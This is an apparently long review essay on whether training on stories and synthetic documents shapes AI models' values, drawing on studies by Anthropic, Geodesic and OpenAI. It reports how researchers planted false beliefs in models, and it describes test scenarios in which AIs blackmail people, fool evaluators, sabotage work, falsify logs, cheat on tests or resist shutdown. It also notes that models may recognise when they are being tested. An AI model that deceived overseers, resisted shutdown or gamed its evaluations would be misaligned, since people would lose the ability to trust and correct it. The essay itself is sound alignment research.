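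However, when the researchers mixed the stories with text resembling ordinary pretraining data, the base model picked up the habits much less strongly. Chat models still picked up simple habits when the stories were mixed with ordinary conversations. Pretraining would dilute any set of stories far more than these experiments did, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much the novels in a model's pretraining text influence it.

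### A Yale sweatshirt

Helpful and dismissive characters differ in more than helpfulness. A dismissive one gives shorter answers, for example, and the narrator may treat the two differently. To remove such differences, the researchers wrote stories with a blank for the name of the university on the helper's mug or sweatshirt. They filled it with either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. The university plays no other part in the story.

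When the other character says they are confused, helpers from one group of universities start mentioning otters, and helpers from the other group start mentioning octopuses. The researchers again swapped the animals in a second dataset. After this training, GPT-4.1 showed the elite group's habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's habit in 21.7%.

The effect went in the same direction in all six combinations of animals and narrative styles that the researchers tried with GPT-4.1, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. With Kimi-K2.6, the gap was large at one learning rate (44.7% against 13.0%) and nearly vanished at a higher one (26.5% against 23.3%). The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. The difference between the two rates suggests that resemblance to the Assistant is only one influence on which character a model follows.

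In a related experiment, the characters argued about whether future generations deserve as much moral weight as people alive today. When the elite characters argued for future generations, GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 54.8% of its answers to open questions, compared with 21.1% when the elite characters argued for people alive today. When the researchers assigned universities to the characters at random, the figure was 27.5%.

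Training on the debates sometimes had a larger effect than who was speaking in them. In a choice between two charities, the original GPT-4.1 gave the future-focused one a probability of 16.3%. This rose to 69.2% after training on stories that argued both sides equally, with universities assigned at random. Giving the future-focused arguments to elite characters added less than three percentage points.

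Nobody trained the Assistant to think of itself as a Yale graduate. Perhaps its wide technical knowledge resembles that of people from such universities, or perhaps playing a well-educated person helped the model do well during assistant training. The model might also defer to prestige. *Story Imprinting* cites some evidence against this. Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility made little difference to whether models believed the claims in synthetic documents, though their documents didn't set two sources against each other. Anthropic admits that even the people shaping the Assistant don't fully know which types of character it draws on.

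### Choosing a character or matching a situation

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers one explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate a wide range of real and fictional characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training response counts as evidence about the Assistant's character, as in the calculation about cheese.

This explains some otherwise puzzling results. Models that learn to write insecure code can start expressing a wish to harm people, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. This doesn't happen if the user in the training examples asked for insecure code. Someone who adds a security hole to a program unasked is probably malicious, whereas someone who does it on request is only following instructions.

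Studies of models' internal activity also provide evidence. Lu and others, as described by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human types. Chen and others found directions for traits such as sycophancy, and showed that both prompts and training could shift a model along them. If a model uses the same internal machinery for the Assistant and fictional people, it is unsurprising that stories about people affect the Assistant.

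The persona selection model can explain the spreadsheet result. In the chat format, the Assistant is the author of the story. An author who keeps describing spreadsheets as a chore probably dislikes them, so the training text is evidence about the Assistant's own tastes. Dearnaley had warned that a model might imitate an author as well as a character. The reported versions of the spreadsheet experiment all used the chat format, so they can't rule out this explanation.

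The bees and crows are much harder to explain. Under the theory, a character who answers a request for a story with one about a bee-obsessed clerk is a competent, slightly eccentric writer. That doesn't imply that the Assistant will bring up bees when a user rules out marble tiles. No familiar type of person does that, so the model can't have selected one from its pretraining text. The base model also picked up the habits without the chat format, when the Assistant wasn't the author of anything.

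The earlier formula, in which a model's behaviour is an average over the characters it might be playing, explains only part of this result. Suppose that after training, helpful characters mention bees 60% of the time and dismissive ones mention crows 60% of the time. If the Assistant's weight is five sixths on "helpful" and one sixth on "dismissive", it will mention bees in 50% of conversations and crows in 10%, which are roughly the observed rates. A system message that swaps the weights will also swap these rates. Selecting a character therefore explains the difference between 50% and 10% quite well, but it doesn't explain why the 60% figure was close to zero before training. The stories must have changed how helpful characters behave in general, and this changed the Assistant's behaviour too.

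Someone who favours the persona selection model could accept this and say that the stories taught the model a new fact about helpful people. That seems reasonable, but it adds substantially to the theory, because training on stories about other characters would then change the Assistant even if the stories don't mention it. Marks and colleagues don't insist that their account is complete. They also discuss the possibility that a model simulates a whole narrative that includes the Assistant. In that case, a helpful character might turn bad because the plot requires it, as it does in the sabotage stories.

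*Story Imprinting* proposes a different explanation, based on the model's internal state. Let $T$ be the trigger, such as an insult, and $B$ the behaviour that follows it. Let $L_T(\text{story})$ be the network's internal state just after the trigger in a story, and $L_T(\text{test})$ its state just after the trigger in a chat. Training teaches the model the pattern

$$L_T(\text{story}) \to B$$

and the behaviour carries over to the chat to the extent that $\text{similarity}(L_T(\text{story}), L_T(\text{test}))$ is high. The internal state reflects everything in the text so far, including how the character has been behaving. A chat in which the Assistant has been helpful therefore produces a state more like the one in a story about a helpful person than the one in a story about a dismissive person.

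This is more than matching words, because the insults and the harmful advice were worded differently in each scenario. The habits also appeared, though less often, when a user gave the trigger in the opening message, earlier than it ever came in the stories. The account applies equally to arbitrary and sensible habits. It also explains rare lapses in which a trained model answered a user with a passage of fiction, as if the trigger had brought back the whole story.

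This account's weakness is that nobody has specified how to measure the similarity between internal states. The researchers infer that two states are similar because a behaviour carried over, so the account could fit almost any result after the fact. The experiment with sarcasm, lists and French supports it best, because the researchers deliberately increased the resemblance and the habit mostly carried over. However, a theory based on characters would have predicted the same result. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by measuring the internal states before training and using them to predict which stories will have the most effect.

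### Whether the character has to be an AI

Dearnaley, Turner and Anthropic all focused on stories about AIs because they assumed that a model learns how to be an AI from other AIs. Preliminary experiments in *Story Imprinting* give some reason to doubt this. When the researchers replaced the human characters with AIs, the Assistant did not pick up the characters' traits significantly more often. Whether a character was helpful seemed to matter more than whether it was an AI.

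An older result suggests the same thing. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues studied an answer in which an AI assistant says that it does not want to be shut down. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output. *Story Imprinting* recounts that one of the most influential documents was about a human struggling to survive in the desert. This is a single case, and the document's influence was only estimated, since nobody retrained the model without it. Evans notes that later work has made influence functions more practical, so researchers could now look for such cases more systematically.

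If human characters influence a model as much as AI characters do, Turner's worry about rogue computers becomes less pressing. Villains may dominate fiction about AIs, but the many considerate doctors and patient teachers in the pretraining text could counter their influence, which is closer to what Riedl expected. Dearnaley's rule that a story's villain must not be an AI would then offer little protection, because a courteous, well-informed human villain might influence the Assistant more than a rude machine would.

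The evidence for this is still limited. The preliminary experiments found no significant difference, but that doesn't show that there is none. They also concerned habits that either a person or a machine could have. Some situations have no close human counterpart, such as working alongside many copies of oneself or without lasting memory, and Marks and colleagues argue that developers should write new characters for these cases. For ordinary honesty and restraint, Anthropic's stories about AIs may have worked because their characters were kind and competent, and similar stories about people might have worked as well.

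## Does the narrative form matter, or only the content?

Training on Anthropic's stories about kind and competent AIs reduced blackmail, but essays about the same AIs might have reduced it just as much. Several experiments compare one form of training text with another, but none keeps everything else fixed. Most compare documents with chats, and documents don't always tell stories.

### The same text as an article and as an answer

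Kutasov and colleagues came closest to holding the content fixed when they rewrote documents about Claude's constitution as chat data. They used several sets of documents, including one on what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, one on how Claude tends to behave in practice, and one on what Claude prefers. In the chat version, a user asks a question and the Assistant answers with the text of a document.

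The team then tested how well each model recalled the constitution, how often it made up details about the constitution, and how it answered open-ended questions about its values. Training on any of the document sets led to better recall and less fabrication than training on the chat data, but only slightly better answers to the open-ended questions.

Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents work better than chats, but they hypothesize that the difference comes from what a model learns from each format earlier in training. It picks up most of its facts from documents, whereas chat data mostly teaches it how to use facts it already has. Suppose the training chats show the Assistant confidently answering questions about a constitution that the model has never come across. The model could conclude that the answers are true, or that the Assistant invents answers on this subject.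 The second conclusion would lead to more fabrication.

If they are right, documents should have a clear advantage in teaching knowledge and a much smaller one in teaching conduct, which is roughly what they found. The chats in this experiment were also unusual, because the Assistant recites an article about itself and never faces a dilemma or helps anyone else with one. The experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting an explanation, and doesn't show that documents would beat good demonstrations, such as the advice conversations that brought misbehaviour close to zero.

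Better knowledge might still lead to better conduct. Among models trained on different mixtures of constitution documents, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. But the mixtures varied widely in size, so training on more text could have improved all three separately.

The models trained on the documents also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". The form of the documents may explain part of this gap, because a document about Claude, like a story, describes somebody in the third person. But it can't explain all of it, because the gap remained when later training included good first-person answers, and it was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

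The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that open discussion lets a model explore details it would miss if the constitution were presented only as a set of instructions. Both kinds are mainly exposition, so this comparison is between styles of explanation.

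### What makes a taught fact stick

Kutasov and colleagues say their result agrees with earlier research on facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models believe false claims that researchers taught them. They counted a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents things it knows to be true.

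The researchers taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by three methods. The first was prompting, for which Claude wrote 20 persuasive system messages and the researchers kept the best. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes the parameters that seem to store a fact. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which used 40,000 documents per claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

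Prompting and documents both led the model to use the claims in loosely related tasks. For example, if the claim is that cakes bake at 450 degrees, the model should allow for extra oven wear when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Mechanistic editing mostly failed such tests.

The other two methods differed when the researchers challenged the beliefs. They either told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back, except when the claim was as implausible as a new law of gravity. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

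*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to get the benefits of both methods. The researchers trained a model on documents, each preceded by a system message that stated the relevant fact, so that the model would learn to believe facts it finds there. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs were weaker under pressure than those from ordinary training on documents.

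These comparisons provide little evidence about form, because they also vary the amount of text and whether the model is trained on it or reads it in a prompt. A system message is short and doesn't change the model's parameters, while 40,000 documents supply about 20 million tokens of training. The results show that training on a claim instils it more deeply than stating it in a prompt, but the training text might not have to be documents.

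In one of their smaller experiments, which bear more directly on form, Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with synthetic chats in which the Assistant takes the false claim for granted. When the loss covered only the Assistant's replies, as is usual in chat training, the chats taught the claims less well than documents did. When the loss also covered the user's messages, the chats did as well as documents, so the conversational format was evidently not the problem in itself.

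The user's messages matter a surprising amount. In Slocum and colleagues' example chat, the user's question is only about a sixth of the words and never mentions 450 degrees. Perhaps a model that learns to predict such questions also learns that people in this world consider baking temperature important, but this is a guess. Whatever the reason, leaving the user's messages out of the loss, as is usual in chat training, could account for part of the gap that Kutasov and colleagues found. Researchers could check this by repeating the training on Kutasov and colleagues' chats with the questions included in the loss.

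In a second experiment, form did make some difference. Slocum and colleagues wrote plain passages that explained each false claim without presenting it as a news report, textbook or other document. The passages were shorter than the documents, so they generated more of them to match the number of tokens. Models still learned the claims better from the documents.

Variety may explain much of that advantage, since plain passages probably resemble one another more than news reports, lectures and recipes do. In another test, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them, and at one extreme every text was a paraphrase of the same brief. More variety hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in other subjects. In Wang and colleagues' hardest test, paraphrases had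 done about as well, so the benefit of variety seems to depend on the test.

The last of these experiments is less encouraging for fiction. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, which were vague, sometimes contradicted the brief and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise them with different priorities. Removing contradictions or stating the claim more directly made the model's beliefs much stronger, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. Good fiction often leaves its point unstated, which this evidence suggests would be a disadvantage. But the documents taught only facts about the world, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that values may work differently.

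### Memos about animal welfare

*Alignment midtraining for animals* compared documents with chats as ways of teaching a value. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 examples of one kind or the other, all favourable to animals.

The documents were policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar texts. They present concern for animals as something competent institutions show and benefit from, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. One memo credits wildlife-friendly planning with more pollinators and better harvests nearby. The chat data consisted of single questions and answers. In one, a user asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer cruelty because nobody inspects the farms, and the Assistant says they can be.

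The researchers tested the models with 26 questions, such as how a city should move a colony of foxes out of a park. A judge model marked each answer on whichever of 13 criteria were relevant, including whether the answer considered the animals' interests and whether it suggested less harmful options. The researchers then trained both models further on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and repeated the test.

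| Later unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

In the first row, the model trained on documents did much better, but it also learned from about 27 times as many tokens. The documents were long and the loss covered all of their text, for a total of 5.12 million tokens, while the Assistant's answers averaged 74 tokens and totaled 0.19 million. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically adopted false beliefs after training on 1 to 5 million tokens of documents. If teaching compassion takes a similar amount of text, 0.19 million tokens of documents might have failed too. This comparison is rough, because Slocum and colleagues taught facts to a much larger model.

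The content differed as well. Many of the documents claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other creatures. The chats show an Assistant being compassionate but don't make this general claim. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the form the same and compared documents that link compassion to AI with documents that promote animal welfare without mentioning AI. Models trained on the first kind were noticeably more compassionate.

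The judge is another possible source of error, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers. When the researchers had three models write documents from the same template, training on Gemini's led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's. The researchers suggest that Gemini's broad training made it better at the task. But the judge might also give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing, which would favour models trained on Gemini's documents.

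The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation. Many questions in the chat data were leading, like the one about yaks, so a model might have learned only to agree with a worried user. When they reworded the questions neutrally and kept the answers, training on documents still worked better, by 7 percentage points.

The advantage of documents shrank quickly with further training. After 2,500 examples unrelated to animals, it was about 6 points, and after 5,000 it was half a point, which was not statistically significant. Part of the change came from the model trained on chats, whose score rose from 40.4% to 51.7%. The researchers suspect this reflects differences in structure between their chats and the later training data. The test may also partly measure how well a model answers questions of any kind, since the untrained base model's score rose from about 10% to between 17% and 20% after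 general instruction training.

The documents probably still had some effect at that point. In another experiment, a model trained on animal documents and then on 5,000 unrelated examples scored 55.7%, while a model trained first on documents about urban density scored 44.8%. But the documents' advantage over questions and answers, which is the relevant result for comparing forms, had disappeared. None of the documents was a story, so even a lasting advantage would not have shown that narrative helps.

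### Forty thousand stories about benevolent beings

One project did compare long stories with more direct text. *Special Persona Training* describes an experiment in which Geodesic Research used about 40,000 stories of around 10,000 words each. To get around a model's expectations about AIs, the stories introduce an invented kind of being that is always good to people, rather than adding good AIs to a body of fiction full of bad ones. After training, a system message tells the model that it is one of these beings.

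The stories take place in settings such as ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China and the Great Depression. They include folk tales, journals and letters, and the being may be an adviser, a village elder or a member of the household. Each story illustrates three principles from Claude's constitution. The beings' name is a placeholder that researchers can replace with an unfamiliar symbol, so that the model has no earlier associations with it.

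Some principles were difficult to illustrate with a plot. A story about opposing racism most naturally has a racist antagonist, and a story about preventing human extinction needs someone who threatens to cause it. It was hard to get the models generating the stories to write such characters. An essay can explain either principle without a villain.

Training on the stories helped, but seemed less effective than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. *Special Persona Training* calls this finding tentative and gives no scores, so the size of the difference is unclear. It still expresses more pessimism about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character, and suggests trying stories as simple and repetitive as cartoons for toddlers.

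The result fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that direct statements matter more than realism. The animal documents also deliberately repeated the same phrases about welfare in many different settings. Together, these results suggest that training text should vary the situation while stating its point plainly and often, which is possible in a story but rare in one of 10,000 words.

The comparison is therefore partly between dense and sparse text. Suppose the direct text has a description of the beings' behavior every 50 words, while a long story has one every 1,000 words and the rest is scenery, dialogue and other events. In the same number of words, the direct text would have 20 times as many descriptions. It could do better for that reason alone, even if a description in a story taught the model more than the same description in the direct text.

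Resemblance to the test could also matter. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Geodesic used many of its own test questions to generate dense documents about well-behaved AIs. For each of those questions, about 2,800 documents showed an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. Stories set in ancient Egypt would be at a disadvantage against such documents, regardless of form. Some of the documents were also fiction, so comparing them with stories wouldn't show whether narrative works better than exposition.

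Geodesic's result is compatible with Anthropic's because the two groups asked different questions. Kutasov and colleagues added stories to their documents, but they didn't test whether adding the same number of tokens of direct explanation would have helped more. Their stories were also much shorter than Geodesic's and more explicit about what the characters thought.

### What a matched comparison would need

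Researchers use "document" for almost any continuous text, which makes the case for stories look stronger than it is. The articles about cake, the memos about wildlife and most of the texts about Claude's constitution have no character who wants something, makes a choice and lives with the result, so their success is evidence for training on documents but not for training on plots. Even the spreadsheet stories in *Story Imprinting* had hardly any plot.

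A direct test would present the same dilemmas and reasons in four forms (stories, essays, demonstrations and preference pairs), using the same number of tokens for each. Researchers could begin with several thousand short briefs, each giving a situation, the options an AI considers, its choice and its reasons. A language model would then turn every brief into all four forms.

For Tern's brief, the demonstration would have to include the same reasons as the story and the essay, so the Assistant would explain its choice before writing the handover notes. The preference pair would add a second response, equally long and fluent, in which the Assistant persuades itself to use blackmail.

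Endings are hard to match across forms. A story or an essay can easily include what happened on Friday, but a demonstration normally stops after the Assistant replies. Researchers could add a later message in which Marek thanks Tern for the notes, or leave the ending out of every form and test its effect separately.

The token count should include only tokens that the loss covers. Given what Slocum and colleagues found about chats, it would also be worth training one set of demonstrations with the loss on the whole conversation. Preference pairs can't be matched exactly, because their loss compares two responses instead of predicting a text. Researchers could instead use the same number of dilemmas and choose the best training settings for each method.

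Even if all the texts had the same number of tokens, one form could state the reasons more often than another. Researchers could require every text to state each reason once, which would make the essays long-winded or the stories brisk, or they could let each form use its tokens in the way that suits it. The first approach would show whether narrative adds anything to the reasons, and the second would show which form works better for the same amount of training. Replacing one form with another of equal length is practical, since Baines and colleagues have already replaced worked examples in documents with descriptions that have the same number of tokens.

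All four kinds of training should begin from the same base model and come before the same general chat training. If the demonstrations came last, as they usually do, they would have an advantage because no later training could weaken their effect.

As in the comparison suggested for the cheese experiment, texts without the reasons would help to separate form from content. If $S$ is a model's score for good behaviour on a test unlike the training dilemmas, the important differences are

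$$\Delta_{\text{form}} = S(\text{story with reasons}) - S(\text{essay with reasons})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasons}} = S(\text{story with reasons}) - S(\text{story without reasons})$$

The first difference measures what narrative adds, and the second measures what the stated reasons add. If demonstrations with the same reasons outperformed both stories and essays, that would suggest that training the Assistant's own responses helps. A small second difference could mean that models infer a character's reasons from the plot without a narrator stating them.

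Researchers would need about 900 test runs for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between blackmail rates of 20% and 15%. They would also need to train several models on each form, because two models trained on the same data can behave differently by chance.

Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate the 20 million tokens of documents they used for each false claim, so four sets of that size would cost about $320 at the same price. Most of the expense would be in training and testing the models.

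## Do values learned from stories carry over to unfamiliar situations?

Developers want a model to behave well in situations that its training text doesn't cover. If a model trained on Tern's story leaves private emails alone but cheats on a programming test, it has learned something rather narrow from the story. Two studies from early 2026, one by Geodesic Research and one by OpenAI, trained models on the same collection of documents about AIs and reached very different conclusions about how far the effects spread. Most of these documents are short and cover a single decision by an AI, and few are whole stories.

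### Four models with different reading about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues at Geodesic trained models from scratch to test Turner's hypothesis that text about misaligned AIs makes models misaligned. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000, so the team could afford to repeat the whole process with different text.

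One model was trained on the ordinary text. Another was trained on the same text after the researchers removed documents that contained terms such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI", or that paired a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including many harmless articles. The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed AIs behaving well. The well-behaved AIs often consider the harmful action before they reject it.

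The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and two actions an AI could take. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor share its developers' goals or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while fooling the evaluators. The researchers asked every question in eight versions, with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%.

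The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns show the results after assistant training, with a system message telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Base model, main questions | Base model, withheld questions | Assistant, main questions | Assistant, withheld questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
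| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, while filtering reduced them only to 31%. But 45% is close to chance, so the ordinary base model already had a weak overall preference for the aligned actions, which the documents strengthened. Strengthening a weak preference is easier than changing the behaviour of a model that reliably chooses to deceive people.

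Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering did less because a model trained on almost no text about AIs in high-stakes situations hasn't learned what a decent AI would do in one. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than those of the other models, which fits this explanation. Adding good examples to the filtered text lowered the rate to 4%, but most of the extra benefit disappeared after assistant training.

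Support for Turner's hypothesis is mixed. Removing text about AIs helped, but adding documents about bad AIs raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points on the main questions and not at all on the withheld ones. Timing made a large difference. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of the documents about bad AIs in a short extra stage at the end, the rates rose to 74% on the main questions and 68% on the withheld ones. Documents about good AIs also had their largest effect on the base model when added at that stage, bringing both rates to about 1%.

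The model trained on text about bad AIs throughout pretraining was given more of it in midtraining, yet it became more aligned during that stage. This doesn't fit the idea that a model's behavior simply reflects its most recent training text, and the researchers have no good explanation for it. They trained only one model per condition, and their error bars cover only differences in question wording, so chance could account for some of these odd results.

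### What the withheld questions rule out

The documents had an advantage on the 2,671 main questions. The researchers had generated thousands of documents from each question, so a model could do well just by learning 2,671 answers.

The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers generated no documents from them. Misaligned choices on these questions fell from 40% to 6%, a relative drop of 85%, compared with 79% on the main questions. The documents should have helped much less here if the model had mostly learned individual answers, so this result largely answers the objection that it memorized the test.

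The withheld questions don't answer a broader version of the objection. The same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same dangers, such as deception and the pursuit of power. The options can also be easy to tell apart, as in the question about the successor, where the bad option openly involves misleading the evaluators. A model that has read millions of documents praising honesty and deference could pick the option that sounds more like them without being any less likely to use Marek's affair against him. The withheld questions show a modest kind of generalization, in which the lesson carries over to new dilemmas in a familiar format.

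The personality test's questions were a little less like the training text. In one item, a user asks whether it is okay to destroy a rival's business in revenge, and the options range from talking to the rival to hacking her systems. Training on text about well-behaved AIs lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but barely affected broader traits such as agreeableness. Assistant training then removed most of the differences between models.

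Fiction did much worse on the test than the targeted documents. The researchers first tried midtraining on 5,219 long works, averaging nearly 170,000 tokens each, that added a kindly AI to out-of-copyright fiction. In a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. They also tried about 29,000 of the stories about invented benevolent beings. The model trained on these stories did make fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model when the prompt told it that it was one of the beings.

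Long stories spend most of their words on things other than values, and the researchers suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may also be too small to apply a lesson about kindness on a raft to a decision about its own successor. If so, larger models might learn more from fiction. Only the targeted documents covered the dilemmas in the test, so the comparison shows just that stories about good characters in everyday situations are an inefficient way to prepare a small model for such questions. Stories about an AI facing the same dilemmas might have done much better.

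### The same models after assistant training

The researchers then gave all the models most of Olmo 3's assistant training, which included about two million demonstrations and 260,000 preference pairs but no reinforcement learning. Afterward, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about good AIs. The gap shrank from 36 percentage points to 25, so most of the benefit remained.

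Part of the reason may be that the assistant training covered different dangers. Its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for harmful or toxic material, while the test concerns AIs that deceive people or seek power. The documents filled this gap, so a developer whose demonstrations already covered deception and power-seeking would probably gain less from them.

Results for other models suggest that a model can get a low score without the documents. Olmo 2, a model of similar size that had none of them, made misaligned choices on 8% of the main questions and 4% of the withheld ones with the same system message. It differs from Geodesic's models in many other ways, so we can learn little from the comparison about how the documents work. But 34% looks like an unusually weak starting point next to Olmo 2's results, and a developer with a better one would have less to gain.

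No version of the pretraining text consistently protected the models against bad training later on, either. When the researchers finetuned the four models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all four developed emergent misalignment.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI tested the documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. Its researchers took a model of that size after ordinary pretraining and made three versions. They trained one on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and left the third unchanged. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions.

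The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The three models ended up about equally capable. In every test, they asked the models to reason before answering, whereas Geodesic's models had simply picked an option.

On Geodesic's own questions, the model trained on documents about good AIs did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in Geodesic's study, partly because all three models did much better to begin with. The differences were even smaller on the withheld questions, so a close match between documents and questions seems to have helped these models more than it helped Geodesic's.

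The researchers then ran seven chat-based tests. One measured how well the models followed OpenAI's Model Spec. Another looked for deception in real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had selected because they tended to provoke it. Others included a version of the blackmail scenario and a set of difficult questions about people's long-term interests in areas such as health and law. On five of the seven tests, it made little difference whether a model had read about good AIs or bad ones. On the other two, the models that had read about good AIs did better on the blackmail test but worse on the questions about people's interests.

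The agentic tests resembled the training documents even less. Some gave the model a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. Others used programming problems that cannot be solved honestly, so any model that passes must have cheated. Of the three models, the one trained on documents about good AIs was the best at avoiding colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but the worst at a task that involved verifying long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

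These results give strong reason to doubt that the 9% in Geodesic's study would carry over to a working agent. The model had clearly learned something from the documents, since they still had the intended effect on questions like the ones they came from, but it didn't apply this reliably when writing a program or keeping a log.

### Why reading about bad AIs might help

Both kinds of document helped in OpenAI's chat tests, which is the most surprising part of those results. The models trained on either kind did at least as well on every test as the model trained on neither, and substantially better on blackmail and on the questions about people's interests.

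OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more salient. A model that has read a lot about AIs deciding whether to deceive people or resist shutdown would be better at noticing when these issues come up, whatever those AIs chose. Later reinforcement learning might then teach it good behaviour more efficiently. OpenAI has not tested this hypothesis.

Two differences help to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the AIs' conduct. If $S$ is the share of aligned choices, then

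$$\Delta_{\text{conduct}} = S(\text{good AIs}) - S(\text{bad AIs})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{topic}} = \frac{S(\text{good AIs}) + S(\text{bad AIs})}{2} - S(\text{no documents})$$

If models simply copied the AIs they read about, those AIs' conduct would have a large effect, whereas under the salience hypothesis the topic would matter more. On the main questions in Geodesic's table, conduct had an effect of roughly 42 percentage points in the base models and the topic 15. After assistant training, the effect of conduct fell to about 12 points and that of the topic rose to 18. The model that had read about bad AIs now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, 21% against 34%.

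Tice and colleagues explain this reversal similarly, suggesting that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. But the reversal depends on timing. When the documents came only in midtraining, as they did in OpenAI's experiment, conduct still made a difference of about 29 points after assistant training, and topic about 5. Models trained on documents about bad AIs only in midtraining remained worse than the ordinary model. The results from the small models therefore support the salience hypothesis only when the bad examples come early.

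There are other possible explanations. OpenAI's comparison model wasn't midtrained on anything in place of the documents, so any 340 million tokens of decent prose might have had some of the same effect. Midtraining a model on documents about an unrelated topic would test this. The documents may also have made the models better at recognizing tests. One sample describes "a controlled study" in which researchers watch how an AI monitor responds to a flaw in some code, and a model that has read thousands of such reports might suspect that an inbox containing both an affair and a replacement notice is a test. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for this.

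Test recognition would explain the improvement on blackmail better than the improvement on health and law questions, because those questions have little to do with AIs under observation. Recognizing a test is also unlikely to help much in conversations based on real ChatGPT use, where the documents made no substantial difference.

The salience hypothesis can't fully explain how such documents work in general. Hu and colleagues' documents about a cheating Claude had the same topic as their documents about an honest one, but the two sets mostly moved behaviour in opposite directions.

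### Why Anthropic's results look better

Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training text. OpenAI found almost no such benefit from documents about well-behaved AIs. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
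|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Various AIs, each facing one decision | The same | Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million if added late | 340 million tokens | From 14 million to over 300 million tokens |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini | Claude models |
| Training afterwards | Assistant training with some safety data | Reasoning training without safety data | Generic chats in the first story experiment |
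| Main tests | Choices between two actions | The same choices, chats and agentic tasks | Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime |

A shortage of data seems unlikely to be the main problem, though OpenAI's researchers wonder whether 340 million tokens was too little. Anthropic's first set of stories had a significant effect with 14 million tokens, and Geodesic's 500 million late tokens had a larger effect on its base model than ten times as many tokens spread over all of training. A larger model trained on far more ordinary text may need more documents to change its predictions, but Claude is also such a model.

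The stage of training doesn't clearly distinguish the two companies' experiments either. OpenAI added its documents after pretraining and before any assistant training, as did Anthropic in its first story experiment. Li and colleagues added theirs even later, to models that were already assistants, and still got large improvements. However, OpenAI trained on its documents without mixing in ordinary text, and its researchers list the mixture as something to vary.

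Model size could explain why long stories failed in Geodesic's small model, which is also too weak for agentic tests, but it can't easily explain a difference between o4-mini and Claude, which are both far more capable.

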